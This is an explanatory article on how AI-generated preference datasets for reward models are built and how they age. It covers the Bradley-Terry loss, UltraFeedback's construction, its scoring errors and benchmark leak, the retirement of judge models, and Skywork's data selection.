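# AI-generated preference datasets for reward models: how they are built and how fast they go out of date

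## Preference data, reward models and what "out of date" means

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts for a language model, each with two answers and a label that marks one of them as better. The better answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected", and together they make a preference pair. Developers use these pairs late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate given answers. SFT requires somebody to write good answers first, while a preference label only requires a judgment about which of two answers is better. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people and models can both tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

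The first large preference datasets held human judgments. Since 2022, language models have increasingly written the answers and judged which is better. Those models fall behind or go out of service within a year or two, but the datasets stay in use, so a team training a model today may well be using answers from models that nobody runs any more. Whether that does harm depends on how the team uses the answer pairs in training and on what has become outdated.

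### From a pair to a score

The classic use of preference pairs is to train a reward model. This is a language model with a small extra layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Lambert derives the training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item *i* has a hidden strength *p* greater than zero, and that the probability of *i* beating *j* is its share of the two strengths:

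$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A neural network can more easily output any number at all than only positive ones, so one writes each strength as *e* to the power of a score *s*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the chosen answer's term leaves a function of the difference between the scores:

$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+e^{s_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_c-s_r)}} = \sigma(s_c-s_r)$$

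The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the network weights that make the actual labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model gives the label a probability of about 73% and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 50% and the loss would be 0.69. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give it a probability of 27%, and the loss would be 1.31.

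Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have produced the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. The labels therefore show only which answer in a pair is better, not whether either is good. Both answers can be wrong, or both right, and Lambert notes that a model can still learn from them if the label is sound. This matters for old data, because a pair of mediocre answers may still be ranked correctly.

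The loss also gets flatter as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the other. The slope with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.27 at a difference of 1 and only 0.05 at a difference of 3, so training on a pair with a large difference barely changes the model. If the label on a pair with a difference of 3 is wrong, however, the magnitude is 0.95, and training moves the scores in the wrong direction.

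Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model they want to improve. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) expresses the goal as the expected score minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

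Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. For each answer, it divides the probability the policy gives that answer by the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, then takes the logarithm. It subtracts the rejected answer's value from the chosen answer's, multiplies the result by a constant, and uses that in place of the score difference in the loss above. Lambert implements this calculation in four lines of code.

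In both methods, the answers in the pairs can come from the current policy or from another source. On-policy data are pairs whose answers come from the current policy. Static data, also known as off-policy data, are pairs collected once, usually from other models, and they don't change as the policy does. In reinforcement learning theory, "on-policy" strictly means that each update uses data from the newest version of the policy. Lambert explains that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely and include answers from a closely related model. Any downloaded dataset is static for practical purposes. Training with a reward model mixes the two kinds, because the policy's answers are new but the scores come from a model trained on old pairs.

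### Why AI ratings replaced human labels

The main reason for using AI ratings, which are scores or comparisons by a language model, was price. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI rating at less than one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, with a human-labelled sample costing $1.30 and a synthetic one costing $0.0102 in a helpfulness dataset and $0.0194 in a summarization dataset. The synthetic figures include the cost of writing the answers.

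The human figure is a rough estimate. It comes from dividing the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project spent on crowdworkers by the project's 39,000 to 45,000 samples, and it covers only labour. Teams with their own staff can pay less. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for trained annotators using search engines and AI tools. The cost of AI labels has fallen faster. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated six cents for an AI label at GPT-4's prices, against 67 cents for a human one. Those six cents covered two passes of the judge over each pair, while Banerjee and colleagues got 32 passes for one or two cents with a smaller, newer judge.

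Human collection is also slow. Liu and colleagues used fewer than twenty annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels in total. Lambert describes a typical small contract with an outside firm as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Much of the early data is discarded while buyer and vendor settle what they want, and buyers have to book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. If the buyer's training pipeline is not ready when the data arrive, the policy may have changed by the time it is.

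Human preference data is also scarce outside the large companies. Vendors' standard terms often forbid publishing it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, and they are small. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, lists 10,000 pairs for HelpSteer2 and 40,000 for HelpSteer3.

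Banerjee and colleagues tested whether models learn as much per dollar from cheap AI-generated labels as from human ones by spending equal budgets on each. They trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, and had another language model compare their outputs with reference answers. On helpfulness, the synthetic data delivered most of their benefit within a few hundred dollars. Between $100 and $1,000 buys only 76 to 769 human-labelled examples, and models trained on that many HelpSteer3 examples stayed close to their starting performance. Human data caught up on helpfulness at $13,000, beating the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but never caught up on summarization.

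The synthetic curves flattened early, though, and one model got worse with more data, with its win rate on helpfulness falling from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 level. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a single small model writing all the answers, and a single judge labelling them, soon stop adding new information. A language model picked the winners, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the training data. So the experiment makes a strong case for AI ratings at small budgets and a weaker one at large budgets. Consistent with this, Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased.

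### Where the idea came from

The first large documented use of AI ratings for this purpose was *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022). Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They took prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful output and had a model answer each one twice. For each pair of answers, they gave a model a multiple-choice question asking which was better according to a principle from a short written list, the "constitution". The model's choices became the labels. They mixed these with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that model to train the policy. They named the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

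One of their motives was to avoid collecting new human labels whenever a change in what the assistant should aim for made the old ones out of date. Developers can instead edit a written list of principles and have the model label the pairs again.

Constitutional AI still used human labels for helpfulness, so it left open whether AI ratings could replace human ones entirely. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels directly, using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. They gave the judge two candidate answers and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2". They then repeated the question with the order swapped and averaged the results to cancel any preference for whichever answer came first. This yields a graded label such as 60 to 40, which trains the reward model toward a modest score difference (about 0.4) instead of an ever larger one.

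Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the SFT baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The policy trained on AI labels gave more harmless answers, at 88% against 76%. Yet on summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices correctly 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. A reward model's accuracy on a test set of pairs is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful it will be in training, so claims about ageing call for caution if they rest on such tests alone.

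A 2026 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The important questions are then how close the two probabilities are and where the remaining bias leads. Open datasets built this way began to appear in 2023, and UltraFeedback was the first prominent one.

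### From prompts to pairs

Most synthetic preference datasets are built in the same four steps. Developers collect prompts, source models answer them, a judge rates the answers, and a rule turns the ratings into preference pairs. The helpfulness dataset of Banerjee and colleagues is a small, unusually well-documented example.

Their prompts came from a language model too. They gave it a randomly drawn description of a person and had it write what that person might ask, in conversations of one to three turns. The same eight-billion-parameter model then answered the last turn twice, with different random seeds. More commonly, as Melikidze and colleagues describe, a pool of different models answers each prompt, so the answers vary more in quality.

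For the rating step, Banerjee and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3-32B, compare the two answers 32 times in random order. A judge can instead score each answer by itself, say from 1 to 5. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that nearly everyone ends up training on comparisons and keeps such scores as extra information.

In this case, the majority winner became the chosen answer, and the 754 pairs with tied votes dropped out, leaving about 105,000. With more than two answers per prompt, developers also have to decide which answers to pair, for instance the best with the worst or the best with a random one. *Nemotron-Cascade* built some pairs by having a stronger model write deliberately bad answers and a weaker model write good ones. It found that the reward model could otherwise tell the two apart too easily, and the slope of the loss shows that easy pairs teach it little.

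A few kinds of preference pair need no judge. In mathematics, a correct solution can be the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. If a prompt requires a reply in lowercase letters, a few lines of code can check which answer complied.

Writing the conversations and answers for the helpfulness dataset cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67. A larger source model or fewer votes per pair would narrow that gap. Still, anyone updating an old dataset should expect new labels, not only new answers, to take a good part of the budget.

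### Four ways to lose value

Researchers use "stale" in two senses. Some apply it to a dataset whose answers the current policy can beat, others to a reward model that scores answers unlike those it was trained on. The judge and the prompts can also go out of date. These four problems are worth distinguishing because a dataset can have one without the others, and the remedies differ.

The answers in a preference dataset can go out of date, since a dataset from 2023 contains answers from 2023 models and a 2026 policy may write better ones on its own. *StalePO* (2026), a paper on machine translation, defines this formally using the dimensions on which a translation can be judged, such as accuracy, fluency or correct terminology. A preference dataset is stale with respect to a policy if, for a non-negligible share of its examples, the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the policy on a small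 subset of those dimensions and loses to it on all the others.

The definition is based on the example of human post-editing, where translators correct a machine's draft. Firms cannot afford a new round of corrections each time they replace the translation model, and the corrected texts keep the old model's vocabulary and sentence patterns. An old correction might get a client's product names right but otherwise read worse than the new model's output. Training the new model to imitate that correction would fix the names but make the rest of the writing worse, while discarding it would lose the correct names.

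How much harm this does depends on the training method. SFT on the chosen answers teaches the model to copy their weaknesses. A reward model learns only which answer in each pair is better, so in principle it can still learn from answers much worse than the policy's current ones, provided the differences within each pair reflect what developers care about. DPO is in between, because it learns from the contrast between two answers but does so by changing the probabilities of those answers.

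The judge can go out of date separately. A better judge would label some of the old pairs differently, and the old mistakes stay in the data until somebody rates the pairs again. In long projects, judges go out of date before the work is finished. Liu and colleagues began with judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in their final stage added newer models that could search the web and replaced the weaker general ones.

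When a judge is withdrawn, the existing labels remain as good as they were, but nobody can extend the dataset by the same standard or check how the judge would have treated a doubtful case. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly because the owner of a closed model might change it during a study. But the price page they used to calculate costs soon stopped listing those models, and they had to cite an archived copy from July 2026. This was only an inconvenience, because anyone with the hardware can still run the models, whereas a closed model becomes unavailable when its company retires it.

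Prompts can lose value even if every answer and label is new. As source models improve, more of them answer a given question correctly, leaving only wording, length or chance to separate two answers. The judge still has to pick one, so the label may record a difference that hardly matters. For example, a prompt that used to test whether a model could do long division now mostly tests how it lays out the working.

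Prompts can also overlap with benchmarks, and a reward model or policy trained on a test question will look better than it is. Liu and colleagues removed every pair whose text shared a run of thirteen tokens with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five tokens, and used a language model to set aside common phrases that had matched by accident. Around 23% of what the original filter flagged turned out to be harmless. This cleaning covers only the benchmarks that exist at the time. If somebody later builds a benchmark from the same public source of prompts, the dataset becomes contaminated even though its contents haven't changed.

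The last kind of decline occurs in the reward model trained on a dataset. The model learns to score the answers in its training data and has to extrapolate for anything else. Lee and colleagues describe how this happens within a single training run. The reward model is trained on answers from the initial policy, but as the policy changes, its new answers look less and less like the original ones. Developers can periodically collect new pairs and retrain the reward model, which takes time. They can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each new answer directly from 1 to 10, which Lee and colleagues also tried. This avoids the gap between old pairs and new answers, but it requires running a full language model as judge throughout training.

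The same thing could happen over years, across generations of models rather than stages of training one policy. A reward model that learned to rank answers from 2023 models correctly might rank answers from 2026 models badly, even if every label in its training data was right. It would need to be trained on newer answers, or to have learned something from the old ones that still holds for the new, because better labels on the old answers would not fix the problem.

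## UltraFeedback: answers from seventeen models, rated by GPT-4

A group based mainly at Tsinghua University released UltraFeedback in autumn 2023, when developers of open models had little preference data. Human-labelled datasets were small or covered a single task such as summarization, and the AI-labelled data of Bai and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues was also narrow. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) aimed for both size and variety in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*. Their dataset has about 64,000 prompts, four answers to each, and more than a million ratings and comments from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It yields 340,025 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled set in their comparison.

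### Six sources of prompts, seventeen of answers

The prompts came from six public collections. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a comparison of training methods and datasets, give the number from each:

| Collection | Content | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Standard language-processing tasks, written as instructions | 20,939 |
| ShareGPT | Conversations with ChatGPT that users chose to share | 19,948 |
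| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a language model made progressively harder | 10,000 |
| UltraChat | Conversations that language models generated | 9,929 |
| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | 2,339 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 811 |

All prompts are single-turn. Cui and colleagues had no time or budget for longer conversations, and they did not set out to include prompts about safety.

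UltraFeedback collected answers from seventeen models. Three were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard. Ten were versions of Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 or models built on them, ranging in size from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The other four were MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B. Four models, drawn at random, answered each prompt.

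Each model therefore answered a little under a quarter of the prompts, or about 15,000. By the same arithmetic, about 42% of the prompts got no answer from any of the three commercial models, so the best answer to those prompts came from an open model from 2023.

Cui and colleagues worried that if strong models wrote in one style and weak models in another, a reward model could learn to score style instead of quality. To prevent this, they included several sizes of the same model family, such as WizardLM with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models from one family tend to write alike but differ in quality, so the same style appears in both good and bad answers.

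To vary the answers further, Cui and colleagues gave each model a randomly drawn principle along with the prompt. For each quality they cared about, they wrote one principle by hand and had GPT-4 write ten more like it. One principle was to hedge with phrases such as "I guess" when unsure, and another was to end the answer with a percentage for the model's confidence. This produced 255,864 answers, four for each of 63,966 prompts. The paper reports 63,967 prompts, so one is apparently missing.

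### How GPT-4 rated the answers

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Instruction-following measures how well the answer does what the prompt asked, within any limits on style or format. Truthfulness measures whether it agrees with the facts and the prompt and doesn't contradict itself. Honesty measures whether it expresses doubt where there is reason for doubt, and helpfulness measures whether it is useful and correct.

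A language model's scores can vary from one run to the next, and if the prompt only asks for a number from 1 to 5, the meaning of each number is unclear. Cui and colleagues took four measures to reduce these problems. They asked GPT-4 to score one aspect at a time, which gave it a narrower question. They also gave it a written definition of each score. For instruction-following, 1 means the answer is irrelevant, 4 that it deviates in minor ways, and 5 that it meets every requirement. They showed GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt in the same request, which made it more likely to apply one standard to all of them. Finally, they required it to write a reason for each score.

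These measures reduce random variation but do little to correct a judge's systematic preferences, such as for long answers or its own. GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the source models. The GPT models got the highest average scores on all four aspects, which may reflect quality, self-preference or both.

In a separate round, GPT-4 saw each answer alone. It had to comment on the answer as a teacher would, suggest improvements without giving away the solution, and give an overall score from 1 to 10. Each answer therefore has four aspect scores and one overall score, and developers had to decide which kind to use.

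### From four scores to one pair

Cui and colleagues print one real case from the dataset, a question about the best time to take vitamin D. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B-Instruct a 3, its own answer a 4, and Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. It took a point off its own answer for saying too little about what affects the timing. The paper shows only this aspect, so the table below adds hypothetical scores for the other three:

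| Answer from | Instruction-following (real) | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| UltraLM-13B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |

A common rule is to use the answer with the highest average rating, here Llama 2 70B Chat's, as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. The quality gap, which is the difference between their average ratings, is then equally likely to be 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25 points.

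So with four answers and no ties, this rule pairs the two best answers for a third of all prompts. Ivison and colleagues used a version of the dataset with 60,908 pairs, about 20,000 of which would match the best answer with the second best. The labels on these pairs are the least certain. In the example, one more point for GPT-4's answer on helpfulness would have produced a tie. Pairing the best answer with the worst would avoid such near-ties but would produce more easy pairs.

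Ties are common because the average of four whole numbers from 1 to 5 can take only seventeen values. When Ivison and colleagues built pairs for an experiment on parts of the dataset, they drew the rejected answer only from those that scored lower than the preferred one, so they never paired two answers tied for first place.

Cui and colleagues didn't use this rule for their own reward model. Four answers can form six pairs, and they used nearly all of them: 340,025 of a possible 383,796. The missing 11% are probably ties. They also subtracted a margin *m* from the score difference in the usual loss:

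$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r - m)$$

The margin is the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.39 with a margin of 0.25 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when GPT-4's ratings differ more.

### What developers did with it

The reward model, UltraRM, started from Llama 2 13B. Cui and colleagues measured how often it agreed with the human choices in four preference datasets. Trained on UltraFeedback alone, it agreed 66.8% of the time on average, against 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but those three came from the same sources as three of the four tests. The fourth test, WebGPT, is a better measure of what the added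 data contributed, because neither version had trained on any WebGPT data. Agreement on that test barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.2%.

Cui and colleagues then used UltraRM to improve UltraLM-13B, an open chat model. In one experiment, UltraLM wrote several answers to each prompt and UltraRM picked one. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, UltraLM won 76.5% of the comparisons with one answer per prompt, 84.6% when UltraRM chose from two and 91.5% when it chose from sixteen. In another experiment, reinforcement learning with UltraRM raised UltraLM's average win rate on three chat benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%. UltraLM gained only one point on question-answering tests with fixed answers, so the training improved the way the model answered more than its knowledge.

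GPT-4 both rated the training data and picked the winners on those chat benchmarks, so the results depend heavily on how closely its judgments match people's. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, only 100 of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (55% to 58%). Guessing would have given 33%. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time.

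The agreement was worse on individual benchmarks. Cui and colleagues took the 266 pairs on which at least two students gave the same verdict and calculated how often their own models had won. Their average win rate over three benchmarks was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. But the win rate according to GPT-4 was 11 points lower than the students' figure on Evol-Instruct and about 15 points higher on UltraChat. These differences largely cancel out in the average.

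GPT-4 and the students also disagreed on reasoning questions, including coding and mathematics. An expert worked out which answers were correct, and the result closely matched the students' verdicts, while GPT-4 had given fewer ties and more losses. If a newer judge changed any of UltraFeedback's labels, those on reasoning questions would probably be among them.

The dataset became well known through Zephyr-7B-beta, a small chat model that the company Hugging Face trained with SFT and then with DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback. In a comparison published by Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test on which GPT-4 scores answers out of 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr was slightly behind, with 90.6% to Llama's 92.7%.

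Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, compared UltraFeedback with thirteen other datasets. They trained the same policy, Tülu 2 13B, on each dataset with DPO and tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks covering six skills. UltraFeedback came first, raising the model's average score from 56.8 to 61.0. Nectar, another synthetic dataset, came second with 59.2, using three times as many pairs. The best human-labelled dataset reached 58.1 with more than 158,000 pairs.

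They also trained two 13-billion-parameter reward models, one on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mixture four times as large. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the UltraFeedback model scored 61.0 and the mixture model 79.8. Yet the policy trained with the UltraFeedback model did slightly better, at 62.2 against 61.6. As in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy on a test set was a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

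### Wrong scores and leaked test questions

Argilla found the first serious defect when it sorted the data by the chosen answers' ratings and saw bad answers among the highest-rated ones. GPT-4's written comments on these answers were highly negative, but their overall score was usually 10, the maximum. Argilla reported the error to the dataset's makers and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples.

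The two thousand answers with a false 10 are less than 1% of the dataset, but the pairing rule made them affect a larger share of the pairs. An answer with a false 10 becomes the chosen one unless another answer to the same prompt also has a 10. If each error affected a different prompt, about 3% of the pairs had a bad answer marked as better. Zephyr's developers had built their pairs from these overall scores.

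While the repair was under way, Argilla built new pairs from the average of the four aspect scores, as in the table above. The chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts, roughly 32,000, so the 2,000 errors can explain only a small part of the change. Most of it occurred because GPT-4's top-scoring answer differed between scoring four answers together on separate aspects and giving each one a single overall score, though some of those differences must come from how ties were broken.

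Argilla then trained a model called Notus using Zephyr's starting point and recipe, changing only the pairs. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 90.6% and 7.34. Changing half of the chosen answers had almost no effect on these scores. Perhaps most changes were between answers of similar quality, or the benchmarks were too coarse to show the difference.

Argilla left open whether overall scores or averaged aspect scores would work better once the errors were gone. Ivison and colleagues compared the two on Argilla's cleaned version of the dataset, and the averaged aspect scores did slightly better, at 61.0 against 60.3. Cui and colleagues had already found that their reward model did three points worse on WebGPT when trained on overall scores. They attributed this to the advantages of rating separate aspects and seeing all four answers at once, but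 the false 10s may also have contributed.

The second defect was contamination, as UltraFeedback contains all the questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Cui and colleagues had searched their prompts for overlaps with three chat benchmarks and removed 48, but left it to users to check for others. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI noticed the TruthfulQA questions after Notus came out, and Argilla added a warning that its published TruthfulQA scores for both Notus and Zephyr were probably unreliable. The cleaned version that Ivison and colleagues used leaves out the TruthfulQA questions.

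In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the leak seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Training Tülu 2 on the cleaned version of UltraFeedback, which has no TruthfulQA prompts, raised its TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 69.3. Training it on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone lowered the score slightly, to 55.7. So UltraFeedback can improve this score even without the benchmark's questions. This doesn't show that Zephyr's result was unaffected by the leak, because the leaderboard that Argilla quotes used a multiple-choice form of the test, while Ivison and colleagues scored written answers.

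*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) raises an objection that correcting the scores would not remove. GPT-4 originally scored four aspects of each answer, none of them safety, but a preference pair records only which answer was preferred. When the more helpful answer is also less safe, the label has to favour one of the two values, and anyone who trains on the pair adopts that choice without seeing it.

### Do weaker source models make worse data?

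UltraFeedback's answers come from models of very different strength, which allowed Ivison and colleagues to test whether that strength matters. They divided the source models into a strong, a middle and a weak group by their average scores from GPT-4. For each group, they kept only the answers from its models and built pairs by the best-versus-random rule for 10,000 prompts. They then trained Tülu 2 13B on each set with DPO:

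| Training data | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average over six skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference data | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Strong source models | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middle source models | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak source models | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The strong models' answers gave the worst average of the three, although the differences are small. Ivison and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments of which answer is better matter more than the quality of the answers.

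If pairs from weak models train a policy as well as pairs from strong ones, then pairs from 2023 need not lose their value when better models appear, even though their source models are weak by today's standards. The loss also gives reason to expect that pairs from weak models would work as well.

However, the gains were so small that the groups had little room to differ. Training on the three subsets improved the starting model by 0.5, 1.3 and 0.7 points, while training on the full dataset improved it by 4.2. The full dataset has six times as many pairs, and it also pairs strong models with weak ones, which the subsets mostly don't. If the groups were about equal in size, most of the usable prompts would have had only two answers from the same group, often of similar quality. The experiment can't show whether the subsets did worse because they had fewer pairs or because the paired answers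 were closer in quality.

A more basic problem is that the experiment doesn't test a policy stronger than all seventeen source models. The policy it used, Tülu 2 13B, dates from about the same time as they do. It is a Llama 2 model, like several of them, and some were clearly better than it was. A policy from late 2026 would beat all seventeen on most prompts, so even the strong group would be weak by comparison.

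GPT-4 also labelled all three groups, so the result doesn't measure the effect of an outdated judge. Mistakes may be easier to spot in weak models' answers, which would have made the weak group's labels more accurate and compensated for its poorer text. Training one policy with DPO can't show whether a reward model trained on old answers will rank new ones correctly.

The same study also divided the data by source of prompt, and Ivison and colleagues concluded that the choice of prompts matters more than the strength of the source models. The average scores support this only weakly. Excluding the tiny TruthfulQA subset, they range from 57.8 to 58.9, barely a wider spread than across the three model groups, and the subsets differ in size. Scores for individual skills varied more. For example, training on ShareGPT prompts gave the best instruction-following of any source but lowered the safety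 score from 91.8 to 87.5. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat prompts were best for coding.

Later projects have kept only UltraFeedback's prompts. The Allen Institute for AI reused them for its Olmo 3 models, and Melikidze and colleagues had thirty newer models answer them, which tests more directly how the dataset has aged.

### No more ratings from GPT-4

Cui and colleagues identify their judge only as "GPT-4" and don't specify whether the ratings came from the March or the June version that OpenAI offered in 2023. Neither version is generally available any longer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the March version shut down on 26 March 2026, and the June version, which also ran under the plain name "gpt-4", was scheduled to shut down on 23 October. By November OpenAI had removed it from the list of models awaiting shutdown. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated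 capacity for a model after its shutdown, but a research group cannot count on that.

Some of the source models have gone too. According to a user's list under the forum post *Deprecation notice*, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were retired in September 2024. The fourteen open models can still write new answers, but rating those answers is harder. Argilla published a recipe for repeating the UltraFeedback process on a small scale, but the OpenAI model it uses as a judge now has to be replaced as well. Choosing a newer closed model only postpones the problem. GPT-4o, one of the early judges in Liu and colleagues' project, shuts down on 14 January 2027.

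Suppose a developer wants to add a fifth, newer answer to every prompt and have a different judge score it. A 4.5 from that judge may not mean the same as a 4.5 from GPT-4, which also scored each answer alongside the others. The new judge would therefore have to rate all five answers. This would take about 256,000 requests for the whole dataset, with one request per aspect for each prompt, as in the original.

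New prompts are easier to add, because the loss only compares two answers to the same prompt. A dataset can combine pairs rated by GPT-4 with pairs rated by another judge, as long as the same judge rated both answers in each pair. The reward model then learns a blend of the two judges' preferences, including any that conflict.

Developers can still test a replacement judge against GPT-4's stored ratings by having it rate a sample of the old answers and counting how often it picks the same winner. When the two judges disagree, developers can consult only GPT-4's written reasons, the same kind of evidence that revealed the false 10s.

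## Skywork: from 80,000 selected pairs to 40 million

Developers can improve old preference data by discarding bad pairs or correcting labels, without writing new answers. Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, built one dataset in 2024 only by selecting pairs, and a far larger one in 2025 by both selecting and relabelling pairs. Nearly all the answers in both came from datasets that other groups had already published.

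### Seven public datasets, cut to a fifth

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, wanted a small dataset that would do better than the mixtures of several hundred thousand pairs then in use. They merged seven public datasets into a pool of about 378,000 pairs and kept 81,973:

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People and six language models | People | 7,221 |
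| OffsetBias | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 8,504 |
| WildGuardMix | Eight language models | People | 6,709 |
| Magpie Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM | 27,785 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM | 29,682 |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM | 2,030 |
| Magpie Air | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM | 42 |

The four Magpie datasets supply 73% of the pairs. Their makers gave a language model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, so the model wrote the message itself. Each of these prompts then got five answers, and an open reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. ArmoRM's own training data included UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's ratings from 2023 indirectly shaped most of Skywork's labels.

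Before selection, Magpie pairs made up 93% of the pool and risked outweighing the other data. Liu and colleagues scored each Magpie pair by averaging the ArmoRM scores of its two answers. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest. The average is high when both answers are good, so this rule favours pairs of strong answers over pairs with a large gap in quality.

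Oddly, ArmoRM often rated answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 above those from the 70-billion-parameter models. Liu and colleagues suspected that the larger models' answers were too unlike ArmoRM's training data, which would make this an early case of a reward model falling behind the models it scores. They didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that each Llama model generated its own prompts, and the smaller model's prompts may have been easier.

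They corrected the ranking by hand, subtracting 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from the older 70B model's. Only 42 of the small model's 98,000 pairs remained. The correction assumes that stronger source models make better preference data, which Ivison and colleagues' experiment with UltraFeedback did not support.

WildGuardMix contains prompts with both refusals and compliant answers. Liu and colleagues marked the refusal as chosen for harmful prompts and the compliant answer as chosen for harmless ones. They used only adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a model, and kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. When they included all the adversarial pairs, the model's general performance fell by more than its safety performance improved. This is consistent with the loss function, which gives wrongly ranked pairs the most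 influence.

On RewardBench, an 8B reward model trained on the 80,000 selected pairs scored 92.5, compared with 91.8 for the full pool and 86.9 for a rival mixture of 700,000 pairs. For a 27B model, the scores were 93.8, 92.6 and 88.1. Most of the advantage over the rival mixture came from the choice of the seven datasets, since selecting pairs within them added 0.7 points for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 27B model.

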